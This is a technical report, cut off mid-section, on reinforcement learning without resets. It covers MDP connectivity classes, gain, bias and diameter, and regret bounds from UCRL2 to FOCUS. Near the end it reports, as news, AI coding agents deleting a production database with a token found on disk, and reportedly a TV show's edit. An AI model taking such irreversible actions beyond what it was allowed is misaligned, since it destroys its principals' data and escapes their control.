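# Reinforcement learning without resets: why the ergodicity and communicating assumptions fail

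## Markov decision processes and the ways their states can be connected

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most of its theory assumes that the learner can get back to earlier situations, either because a person or a script restarts the environment, as when a new game of chess begins, or because the environment itself lets every situation recur. An agent that operates in the world without interruption has no guarantee of either. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complained that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Stating exactly when the assumption holds requires a model of the environment and terms for how its situations connect.

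### The model

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the *agent* as the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* as everything outside it. At each step the environment is in some *state* $s$ and the agent picks an *action* $a$. The agent then receives a numerical *reward* $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing each action in each state. The definitions below assume finitely many states and actions, and policies that stay the same over time.

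In a simple example, a machine is either working or broken. At each step while it works, its operator can use it gently, with a 0.1 chance of breaking it, or hard, with a 0.25 chance. Either way, the step gives a reward of 1. While the machine is broken, the only action is a repair attempt, which gives a reward of 0 and succeeds half the time.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of time. Over an endless stretch that sum usually diverges. One remedy is to divide by the number of steps, which leads to the average reward defined further down. The commoner one is to shrink distant rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

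$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that the expected discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total in a process that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. They add that this can be a poor description of an ending that depends on the agent's actions.

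An *episode* is a stretch of experience from a starting state to an end point, and a *reset* is the outside intervention that returns the environment to the start. An MDP contains no resets unless the modeller adds them.

### What a fixed policy does in the long run

Under a fixed policy $\pi$, the states of a Markov decision process follow a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. A state is *recurrent* if the chain, started there, returns with probability 1, and *transient* otherwise. Over an endless run, the expected number of returns is infinite for a recurrent state and finite for a transient one.

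Recurrent states fall into *recurrent classes*: sets that the chain never leaves once it has entered, and within which it visits every state again and again. A finite chain has at least one. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, write the transition matrix in blocks that make the structure visible. With two recurrent classes it looks like this:

$$P_\pi = \begin{bmatrix} R_1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & R_2 & 0 \\ S_1 & S_2 & T \end{bmatrix}$$

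$R_1$ and $R_2$ describe moves within each class, $T$ describes moves among transient states, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ describe moves from transient states into each class. The zeros in the top two rows mean that the process cannot leave either class once it enters.

### Five kinds of MDP

An MDP allows many policies, and each has its own chain. The standard classification depends on what those chains have in common.

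A robot moves between three rooms through one-way doors that lead from room 1 to room 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. At each step it can hurry, which gets it through the next door with probability 0.9, or dawdle, which gets it through with probability 0.5. If it doesn't get through, it stays where it is until the next step. Under any policy, it keeps returning to every room. This MDP is *ergodic*, which means that every policy has a single recurrent class containing all the states.

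If we add a shortcut from room 1 to room 3, a robot that always takes it never returns to room 2, so room 2 is transient under that policy. The MDP is no longer ergodic, but it is still *unichain* because every policy has one recurrent class and possibly some transient states. Adding a porch with a one-way door into the original ring would also give a unichain MDP, but no policy could take the robot back to the porch.

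Suppose instead that the robot may wait in a room for as long as it likes. The policy of waiting in every room produces a chain with three recurrent classes, one per room, so the MDP is no longer unichain. But the robot can still walk from any room to any other, so the MDP is *communicating*, which means that for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) explains that ergodicity is a much stronger assumption because it is a condition on every policy, while communication only requires that some policy connect each pair of states.

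Adding the porch back to the ring with waiting, but forbidding waiting on the porch, makes the system *weakly communicating*. This means that it has one closed set of states that communicate with each other, and every remaining state is transient under every policy. A small change can turn unichain systems into one that is only weakly communicating. For example, joining two separate unichain systems by a door in each direction generally produces a system that is not unichain, because a policy can ignore the doors.

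In the last example, room 2 has a cellar that the robot can choose to enter through a trapdoor but can never leave. If the robot avoids the trapdoor, it can circle through the rooms forever, so under some policies the rooms are not transient. Because they also can't be reached from the cellar, the MDP is not even weakly communicating. From here on, *multichain* means an MDP of this sort, in which a choice can be permanent.

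This MDP is not unichain because the robot can stay out of the cellar. If every action in room 2 carried some risk of a fall, every policy would eventually end in the cellar, all three rooms would be transient, and the MDP would be unichain. The unichain condition therefore excludes a permanent disaster only if some other policy would have avoided it forever.

| Example | Ergodic | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
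|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ring with shortcut | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ring with porch | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ring with waiting | no | no | yes | yes |
| Ring with waiting and porch | no | no | no | yes |
| Ring with trapdoor and cellar | no | no | no | no |

Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every unichain or communicating MDP is weakly communicating. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, take these containments from Martin Puterman's standard textbook on MDPs. The unichain and communicating classes overlap, but neither contains the other, as the ring with porch and the ring with waiting show.

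One can check whether a known MDP is communicating by drawing an arrow from each state to every state that some action might lead to, then seeing whether a path of arrows leads from every state to every other. Deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives efficient methods for special cases, such as an MDP with a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy. All these methods assume that the transition probabilities are known, but a learning agent does not know them.

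### Two words with several meanings

The term "ergodic" causes the most confusion. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, cite Puterman for the strict meaning, in which all states form a single recurrent class under every deterministic policy. Lee and Ryu and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also require the chains to be aperiodic, which means that returns to a state are not restricted to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. The ring also meets this requirement, because the robot can stay in place.

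Much of the work on safe exploration and robotics uses the word loosely. For Moldovan and Abbeel, an MDP is ergodic if any state is reachable from any other under a suitable policy; informally, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes the definition over from them. But that is the communicating property, and the ring with waiting has it without being ergodic in Puterman's sense. A reader who meets "we assume ergodicity" in a paper has to look up which of the two the authors need. Here "ergodic MDP" has the strict meaning, and the loose one goes by the name "communicating". (Baumann and colleagues also apply the word to sequences of rewards, which is a different property again.)

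"Multichain" is nearly as ambiguous. In the strict usage that Dewanto and Gallagher describe, an MDP is multichain if at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes, so the ring with waiting would qualify even though every mistake in it is reversible. In the loose usage, which Lee and Ryu follow, the word covers every MDP. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) uses the separate term "noncommunicating" for MDPs that are not even weakly communicating.

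### Gain, bias, diameter and mixing time

Four quantities describe how a policy or an MDP behaves over a long run. The *gain* of a policy is its expected average reward per step from a given starting state:

$$g_\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

LibreTexts' *Markov Chains with Rewards* defines the gain of a chain with a single recurrent class as the average of the state rewards, weighted by the long-run share of time spent in each state. For the machine under gentle use, breakdowns and repairs must balance in the long run, so $0.1\,\mu(\text{working}) = 0.5\,\mu(\text{broken})$. The machine therefore works 5/6 of the time, for a gain of about 0.83. Under hard use, the gain is 2/3.

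The gain ignores everything that happens on the way to the long run. The *bias* records it:

$$h_\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_t - g_\pi(s_t)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

(For periodic chains, the limit is that of a running average of these sums.) Gain and bias together satisfy $g_\pi(s) + h_\pi(s) = r_\pi(s) + \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,h_\pi(s')$, where $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in $s$ under the policy. For the broken machine, the equation becomes $5/6 = 0 + 0.5\,[h(\text{working}) - h(\text{broken})]$, so the difference in bias is 5/3. Over a long run, an operator who starts with a working machine therefore collects about 1.67 more in total, in expectation, than one who starts with a broken machine, and the expected difference never exceeds that amount. The largest such difference between two states is the *span* of the bias.

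Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *diameter* to describe how far apart the states of an MDP lie:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s\big]$$

A repair takes 2 steps on average. The quickest way from working to broken is hard use, which takes 4. The diameter is the larger of these, so $D = 4$. The time to reach "broken" counts even though nobody wants to arrive there, because the diameter does not depend on the states' rewards.

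The *mixing time* measures how fast a chain forgets where it began. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, define it, for a policy with one recurrent class, as

$$\tau(\pi) = \min\Big\{t : \sum_{s'} \big|P_\pi^t(s' \mid s) - \mu_\pi(s')\big| \le \tfrac12 \ \text{ for every } s\Big\}$$

If the machine starts broken and is used gently, the chance that it works is 0 at first, 0.5 after one step and 0.7 after two, and it approaches 5/6 in the long run. The absolute differences from the long-run probabilities, summed over the working and broken states, fall from 1.67 to 0.67 to 0.27, so the mixing time is 2 steps.

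Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, note that with rewards between 0 and 1, the diameter and three times the largest mixing time of any policy are both at least as large as the span of the optimal bias, and that either can be arbitrarily larger. In the machine example, the span is 5/3 and these two upper bounds are 4 and 6. In the ring with waiting, the diameter is finite but mixing time has no finite bound, because a robot that waits in every room never leaves the room where it starts. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) accordingly treats a bound on mixing time as a stronger assumption than weak communication.

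The classes differ in how the gain depends on the starting state. In a unichain MDP, as Zurek and colleagues explain, each policy has the same gain from every starting state. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best achievable gain is the same from every state, but a bad policy can have different gains from different states. For example, an agent that always waits in its starting room receives only that room's reward. In a multichain MDP, even the best achievable gain can depend on the starting state.

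The gain can also jump when the policy changes only slightly. If the rooms of the ring give a reward of 1 per step and the cellar gives 0, a robot that never uses the trapdoor has a gain of 1, while one that uses it on one visit in a million has a gain of 0. The second robot eventually goes down to the cellar and stays there, even though the two policies are nearly indistinguishable in any short record of behaviour. Lee and Ryu credit a 1968 counterexample by Schweitzer with showing that, in multichain MDPs generally, the gain can be a discontinuous function of the policy.

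### The fork

The simplest MDP with a permanent choice, which we call the fork, has a start state with two exits. One exit leads to region A, where every step gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to region B, where every step gives a reward of 0.2. Inside each region the agent can move freely between a few states, but it can never leave the region. The single step from the start state into a region gives no reward.

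The fork is multichain because, under every policy, its chain has at least one recurrent class inside A and another inside B. It is not weakly communicating, since that would require a single closed communicating set with all other states transient. If A were that set, B would have to be transient, but B contains a recurrent class, and the same argument rules out B. The diameter of an MDP is the largest expected travel time from any state to any other under the fastest policy for that pair. No policy leads from A to B, so the fork's diameter is infinite.

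The best achievable gain is 1 from the start and in A, but 0.2 in B. A policy that takes the exit to A with probability $p$ has a gain of $0.2 + 0.8p$ from the start. If it chooses by coin flip, its gain is 0.6, although each run averages either 1 or 0.2 in the long run. The first step earns no reward, which affects the bias but not the gain. It reduces the total reward of an agent bound for A by exactly 1, while taking the wrong exit loses 0.8 at every step from then on.

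An infinite diameter does not always mean danger. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of the Atari game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. A wall with a hole only in its middle is a plausible image of the game, but play that starts from a full wall never produces it, and one such unreachable state makes the diameter infinite. Their remedy is to consider only the states that the agent can reach, provided that it can return to its starting state from all of them. The fork does not meet that condition, so the remedy does not apply there.

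If the agent had a 1 in 100 chance of being reset to the start at every step, the fork would be communicating, and if the regions are small, its diameter would be not much more than a hundred steps. The agent could then try B on one occasion and A on another, and compare them. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves more generally that, with resets, an agent eventually revisits every state its policy can reach, by finishing an episode and starting again.

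Without a reset, the agent passes the fork only once. If it enters B, it will never observe A's reward. Yu and Heidt (2026) note in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that a single trajectory in a multichain MDP may not provide data from all the relevant parts of the state space, so learning may require several. An agent that cannot reset has only one. What could it have learned about the two exits before taking either? Once it is in B, should we judge its performance against the 1 per step it can no longer get, or against the 0.2 it still can?

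## How learning guarantees depend on returning to states

At the fork, an agent that takes the wrong exit loses 0.8 at every step from then on, whatever it learns later. In a communicating MDP, a single wrong action causes only a limited loss because the agent can go back. Proofs that learning algorithms work rely on this at several points. These points are clearest in UCRL2, an algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues published together with their definition of the diameter. Many later algorithms follow the same plan.

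These proofs concern *regret*, in this case the reward that an agent loses relative to the best achievable gain $g^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

In a communicating MDP, $g^*$ is the same from every starting state, so the comparison is fair wherever the agent begins. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret after $T$ steps can't exceed $T$. An agent that never improves has *linear* regret, which grows in proportion to $T$. If regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

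### UCRL2 step by step

The agent knows the number of states $S$ and the number of actions $A$, but not the rewards or the transition probabilities. It repeats a round of four steps. (Jaksch and colleagues call each round an episode, but nothing resets the environment between rounds.)

1. The agent updates its counts. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it records how often it has taken $a$ in $s$, which we write $N(s,a)$, along with the average reward and how often each next state followed. To raise $N(s,a)$, it has to be in $s$ again.
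2. It forms the set of all MDPs that are plausible given these records. An MDP is plausible if its rewards and transition probabilities lie close enough to the observed averages. For transitions, the absolute differences, summed over next states, may come to at most $\sqrt{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)/N(s,a)}$ at step $t$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. Without the constant and the logarithm, this margin is $\sqrt{S/N}$. With 100 states it is 1 after 100 visits and 0.1 after 10,000, so precise knowledge of a state takes many returns to it.
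3. It picks the plausible MDP with the highest achievable gain and computes a nearly optimal policy for it. The computation looks ahead one step at a time. For each action, it moves as much probability as the margin allows to the most valuable next state and takes that probability away from the least valuable ones.
4. It follows this policy until it has taken some action in some state as often in the current round as in all earlier rounds together. For any action it has already tried, that again requires return visits.

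An optimistic agent explores because it assumes that an action it has never taken gives a reward of 1 and leads to the best state. If the action turns out to be worse, the new data lower the estimate and the agent tries something else. That correction is useful only if the agent can still reach other states. At the fork, an agent that enters B learns that B is poor only when it can no longer leave.

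### How the diameter prices a mistake

As long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the gain the agent predicts is at least $g^*$, apart from a small computational error. Its loss per step is therefore at most the gap between the gain it predicts and the reward it gets. Some of that gap comes from overestimating rewards, but more comes from overestimating the chance of reaching good states. This second part is at most the error in the transition probabilities times the difference in value between the best and worst states, where a state's value is the total reward the agent predicts over some number of steps from there.

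The diameter $D$ limits that difference. An agent in a bad state can reach a good one in at most $D$ steps on average and then behave as if it had started there. It misses at most $D$ steps of reward on average, each worth at most 1, so starting in the bad state can't be worse by more than $D$. This argument works only if the agent can get from the bad state to the good one.

The rest is addition. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a step in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ costs at most $D\sqrt{S/N(s,a)}$. Over $n$ visits to the same pair, the terms $1/\sqrt{N}$ add up to about $2\sqrt{n}$. There are $SA$ pairs and $T$ steps to share among them, and the total is largest when the agent visits all pairs equally often, which gives $\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives the bound $DS\sqrt{AT}$. In full, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

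$$\text{Regret}(T) \le 34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

Changing policies can also lose reward, because the agent may start each new policy in the wrong part of the MDP, up to $D$ steps from where it should be. This loss is comparatively small because the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with $T$.

Every algorithm's worst-case regret grows with the diameter $D$. Jaksch and colleagues prove this with an MDP made of about $S/2$ pairs of states, each with one state that gives reward 0 and one that gives reward 1. In the reward-0 state, every action leads to the reward-1 state with probability $4/D$, except for one action in one pair, which has a slightly higher probability. To find that action, the agent has to compare about $SA/4$ candidates, and reaching the reward-1 state takes about $D/4$ steps each time. For any algorithm, there is an MDP of this kind in which its expected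 regret after $T$ steps is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$.

A large diameter $D$ makes learning in an MDP harder than learning which slot machine to play. A player who faces $SA$ machines with unknown payouts can switch between any two immediately, and the best possible regret is about $\sqrt{SAT}$. In an MDP, a bad action can take the agent into a bad region that it needs up to $D$ steps to leave, and the lower bound on regret is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. As $D$ goes to infinity, the upper bound does too, so it no longer guarantees anything.

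Even a finite diameter can make the guarantee very weak. Take an MDP with $D = 1{,}000$, $S = 100$ and $A = 4$, and leave out constants and logarithms. The upper bound is then

$$1{,}000 \times 100 \times \sqrt{4T} = 200{,}000\sqrt{T}$$

Since regret can't exceed $T$, the bound is uninformative until $T$ is larger than $200{,}000\sqrt{T}$. That takes $4 \times 10^{10}$ steps, or roughly 1,270 years at one step a second. Guaranteeing an average loss of no more than 0.1 per step takes a hundred times longer. Including the theorem's constant of 34 would multiply both times by more than a thousand.

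UCRL2 might learn something in a particular MDP of that size in less than 1,270 years, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The formula for the lower bound, $\sqrt{DSAT}$, falls below $T$ after 400,000 steps, or less than five days, although the theorem behind it requires at least ten actions. Much of the later research has tried to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

### Optimism about states that cannot be reached

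A single unreachable state makes the diameter infinite, as the Breakout wall with a hole only in its middle illustrated. The same thing happens in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Fruit and colleagues explain that programmers usually define its states as every combination of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. Some of these combinations never occur. For example, the car can't be moving right at the left edge, because it would have had to pick up that speed further left, where there is no track.

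UCRL2 can't ignore the impossible states as a person would. The agent has never visited them, so in the most favourable plausible MDP they give the maximum reward, and every action has some small chance of leading to them. Suppose the agent has taken an action a million times without reaching a given impossible state. With 100 states, the margin $\sqrt{S/N}$ is still 0.01, and the computation in step 3 can move half of it, 0.005, to that state. In the resulting MDP, the agent reaches the state after about 200 steps on average and receives a reward of 1 on every step after that.

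Since the gain ignores how long the agent takes to reach the impossible state, this imagined future has a gain of 1 however small the chance of getting there. More data make the expected wait longer but leave the gain at 1. All policies with some imagined route to the impossible state look equally good, so the agent keeps switching among them instead of settling on one that works. Its regret therefore grows linearly, even though the environment has no traps.

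Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest treating every unseen transition as impossible and adding extra exploration between rounds, for instance by having the agent take the action it has tried least. This gives the same bounds in the long run, but with a large additional constant for the time before the agent knows which transitions exist.

### The bias span as a better price

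The diameter overstates how much reward is lost to most mistakes. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2009) gives an example with two states. The first gives a reward of $1-\alpha$ per step and has an action that leads to the second with probability $\varepsilon$. The second gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent can never leave it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that keeps taking this action in the first state loses 0.1 per step for about 100 steps, or about 10 in total, before it reaches the second. The diameter is infinite only because the agent can't return to the first state, which it has no reason to do because the reward there is lower.

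The relevant number is the 10, the span of the optimal bias, which we write $H$. Bartlett and Tewari prove that $H$ never exceeds $D$. Their argument is much the same as the one about travelling to the better state, except that only journeys to the best state count. Their algorithm, REGAL, has a regret bound of $HS\sqrt{AT}$ in every weakly communicating MDP.

Unlike UCRL2, REGAL subtracts a penalty for a large span from the gain when choosing among plausible MDPs, so a high gain that takes very long to reach counts for less. In a variant called REGAL.C, the agent is given an upper limit on $H$ in advance and discards every MDP whose span is larger. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and one plausible MDP includes a 0.005 chance per step of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. The span of that MDP is at least $0.5/0.005 = 100$, so an agent given a limit of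 10 can rule it out.

It is unclear where the agent would get such a limit. The original version of REGAL doesn't need one, but the agent would have to know how often it will visit each state in the coming round to set the penalty correctly. Bartlett and Tewari also proposed REGAL.D, which guesses the length of the round and doubles the guess when it proves too short, but Fruit and colleagues later found a major flaw in its proof. SCAL, from *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), made REGAL.C practical to compute, though it too requires the limit as an input.

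Measuring the span first does not solve the problem. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a tight upper bound on the span with high probability. The proof uses pairs of nearly identical MDPs with optimal gains of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The two MDPs have different optimal policies with different spans, and the smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the more data an agent needs to tell them apart.

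### TUCRL and the states the agent has seen

Fruit and colleagues took another route with their algorithm TUCRL (the T stands for "truncated"). The agent divides the listed states into those it has visited and those it hasn't. It could ignore the second group completely, but then it might never discover a part of the environment that it could have reached, and it would have linear regret for that reason instead. TUCRL therefore lets the agent hope for a while. At step $t$, an action that the agent has taken more than about

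$$\sqrt{\frac{t}{SA}}$$

times without reaching an unvisited state has, for planning purposes, no chance of leading to one. Actions that it has tried less often keep their optimistic chance. With 25 states and 4 actions, the threshold is 100 tries after a million steps and 1,000 tries after a hundred million. Because the threshold keeps rising, an action that the agent had written off can fall below it again, and the agent then gives it another chance.

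The regret bound, again without constants and logarithms, is $D\sqrt{\Gamma S A T} + D^2S^3A$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of next states that any action can have. $D$ is now the diameter of only the part of the MDP that the agent can reach, so impossible states no longer make it infinite. In the first term, $S$ and $\Gamma$ also count only the states in this part. The second term covers an early period in which regret may grow linearly.

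In a simulated taxi problem with 500 listed states, of which 100 are unreachable, UCRL's regret grew linearly while TUCRL learned as the theory predicts. Once the unreachable states were removed, the two algorithms performed about equally well. Fruit and colleagues ran this test with margins of error shrunk to a hundredth of the size the theorem requires, so the experiment confirms their diagnosis of why optimism fails but didn't test the algorithm they proved the bound for.

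Each time TUCRL allows again for the possibility that unvisited states are reachable, the agent explores for a whole round and its regret jumps. These jumps become rarer but never stop, and their total grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$. In communicating MDPs, UCRL2's regret eventually grows only like $\log T$. Fruit and colleagues prove that this difference is unavoidable, using a family of MDPs with two states, $x$ and $y$. The agent starts in $x$, where action $b$ leads to $y$ with an unknown probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, however small, the best policy is to take $b$, for a gain of 1. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $y$ is unreachable and the best policy is to take the other action, $d$, for a gain of $\tfrac12$.

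An agent that has taken $b$ many times without result can't tell whether $y$ is unreachable or merely hard to reach. If its regret is to be logarithmic when $\varepsilon = 0$, it can waste only about $\log T$ steps on $b$. But when $\varepsilon$ is positive, $b$ takes $1/\varepsilon$ tries on average to succeed, and this number is also the diameter $D$. The agent will probably settle for $d$ before then, and it won't have tried $b$ often enough until $\log T$ is about as large as $D$, which takes about $e^D$ steps. Until then its regret is linear. With $D = 30$, that is about $10^{13}$ steps, or 340,000 years at one step a second. Fruit and colleagues conclude that in such cases an algorithm should give up logarithmic regret so that it can learn in a reasonable time.

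The proof for TUCRL assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, although the abstract says the algorithm can learn efficiently in "any finite Markov Decision Process". This is the same assumption that ruled out the fork. Fruit and colleagues call it fairly common in practice and give Mountain Car, Atari games and the taxi problem as examples. It holds in such problems because a reset returns the agent to a starting position. The paper leaves open the case where the agent can't return to its starting state.

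### The bounds in 2025 and 2026

The best rate that any algorithm can guarantee in terms of the bias span $H$ is $\sqrt{HSAT}$. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, presented PMEVI-DT, the first practically computable algorithm that reaches this rate, and it doesn't need to know $H$ in advance. Because the span can't be measured, the agent instead estimates differences in bias between states from its own experience and allows any span up to $T^{1/5}$, which exceeds the true value once $T$ is large enough.

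An algorithm guaranteed to reach the optimal regret rate can take a very long time to do so. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate that PMEVI-DT reaches that rate only after about $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, where $H$ is the span, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and a span of 10, that is around $10^{102}$ steps. Their own algorithm, FOCUS, reaches the optimal rate far earlier. They also prove that no algorithm can have an additional regret term smaller than about $H^2SA$ without knowing the span, whereas with that knowledge the term grows only in proportion to $H$.

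The table applies each bound to the earlier example ($D = 1{,}000$, $S = 100$, $A = 4$), with $H = 10$ added. The last column shows how long it takes, at one step per second, for the bound to fall below $T$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Span known in advance? | MDPs covered | Informative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | no | communicating | 1,270 years |
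| REGAL.C, SCAL | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | yes | weakly communicating | 46 days |
| TUCRL | $D\sqrt{\Gamma SAT} + D^2S^3A$ | no | start reachable again from every reachable state | 127,000 years |
| PMEVI-DT | $\sqrt{HSAT} + HS^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}$ | no | weakly communicating | 113,000 years |
| FOCUS | $\sqrt{HSAT} + H^2S^3A$ | no | weakly communicating | 13 years |
| FOCUS | $\sqrt{HSAT} + HS^2A$ | yes | weakly communicating | 5 days |

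Whether an algorithm knows the span greatly affects its guarantee. An algorithm with the optimal rate can have a guarantee that takes effect later than the one from 2010.

For logarithmic regret, the theory of communicating MDPs is nearly complete. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives the slowest possible growth of regret, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that attains it. The algorithm's regret is $K(M)\log T$ plus terms that grow more slowly, where $K(M)$ depends on the MDP. This is consistent with the result about $x$ and $y$, which concerns agents that can't rule out an infinite diameter.

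An agent with low regret still keeps dropping a good policy to check whether an apparently bad one is really bad. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, studied these stretches of bad play. Under the doubling rule in UCRL2's fourth step, and in most of its successors, the stretches get longer over time, because doubling a large count takes a long time. Their replacement rule ends a round after a smaller proportional increase, which makes the stretches much shorter. They prove this for ergodic MDPs, and for communicating ones if the agent knows in advance which transitions are possible. In both cases the agent can check without lasting loss, since it can always return to the good policy and to the states where that policy earns high reward.

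Since 2010, the guarantees have changed mostly in how much reward a mistake loses and what the agent must know beforehand, but they still require that the agent can recover. Weakly communicating MDPs can contain irreversible steps, such as leaving the porch in the earlier example, but every policy eventually takes them, and they never lower the best achievable gain. Bartlett and Tewari considered this the most general class for which such guarantees are possible, because in other MDPs the agent may get stuck in a state from which it can't reach the best rewards. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, confirm that without a condition of this kind, there are cases in which every policy has linear regret.

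Some results cover multichain MDPs, but they change the problem. In *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2024) give the agent a simulator from which it can sample any state and action, so it never has to travel between states. Zamir and colleagues also prove bounds for a different form of regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in region B of the fork would then have to match 0.2 per step. These bounds hold without any assumption about how the states connect.

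## Three ways real environments break the assumptions

Learning guarantees assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, and real environments can prevent this in three ways. *Irreversibility* means that some steps cannot be undone, as when a robot falls down a stairwell and breaks. *Non-recurrence* is milder. The robot is unharmed, but the light, the dust and the people in the corridor will never again be exactly as they were. With *slowness*, the robot could return, but the trip would take longer than its working life. Critics of the ergodicity assumption often treat these as one problem, although a remedy for one can be useless against another.

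### Irreversibility

Yu and Heidt consider irreversibility widespread. A robot may go down a slope that is too steep to climb back up, or take a risky route that permanently damages its parts. They conclude that essentially any real system with decisions that effectively can't be undone is a multichain problem.

That is slightly too broad for how this report uses "multichain". A motor that wears out whatever the robot does is like the porch that every policy leaves, because no choice of policy can prevent the change. The dangerous steps are those that the agent could have avoided forever and that lower its achievable gain.

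Yu and Heidt's own algorithms require prior knowledge of which transitions are possible. They use it to divide the MDP into regions where the agent can circulate indefinitely, and then learn for each region whether to stay or leave. At the fork, the agent would know that it could not leave A or B after entering, but not which region gives more reward.

Deleted data is the obvious example for software agents. In April 2026 PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database. According to founder Jeremy Crane's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume-level backups with a single command to the cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account that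 the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call a deletion command that took effect immediately and had no undo option. The same deletion made through Railway's dashboard could have been undone within 48 hours.

The best-documented case of an AI agent doing seemingly permanent damage turned out to be reversible. Crane at first believed the data was gone for good, but Railway restored it, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the command would also remain reversible for 48 hours.

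Another Railway customer had lost a database volume on 13 April and asked for any surviving snapshot. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the same command deletes data immediately and permanently. It is unclear who or what issued the command. The two cases suggest that whether a deletion is permanent depends less on the command than on what copies exist elsewhere and whether anyone will restore them. Neither an agent nor Crane could work that out from the command alone.

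In a later case, nobody recovered the lost work, and the cause is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) reports that the Swedish version of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit after a backup system failed. Sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". The raw footage survived, but the makers had to edit the whole season again. In MDP terms, the earlier state can be reached again, but only after months, so this case is closer to slowness than to a trap.

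### Non-recurrence

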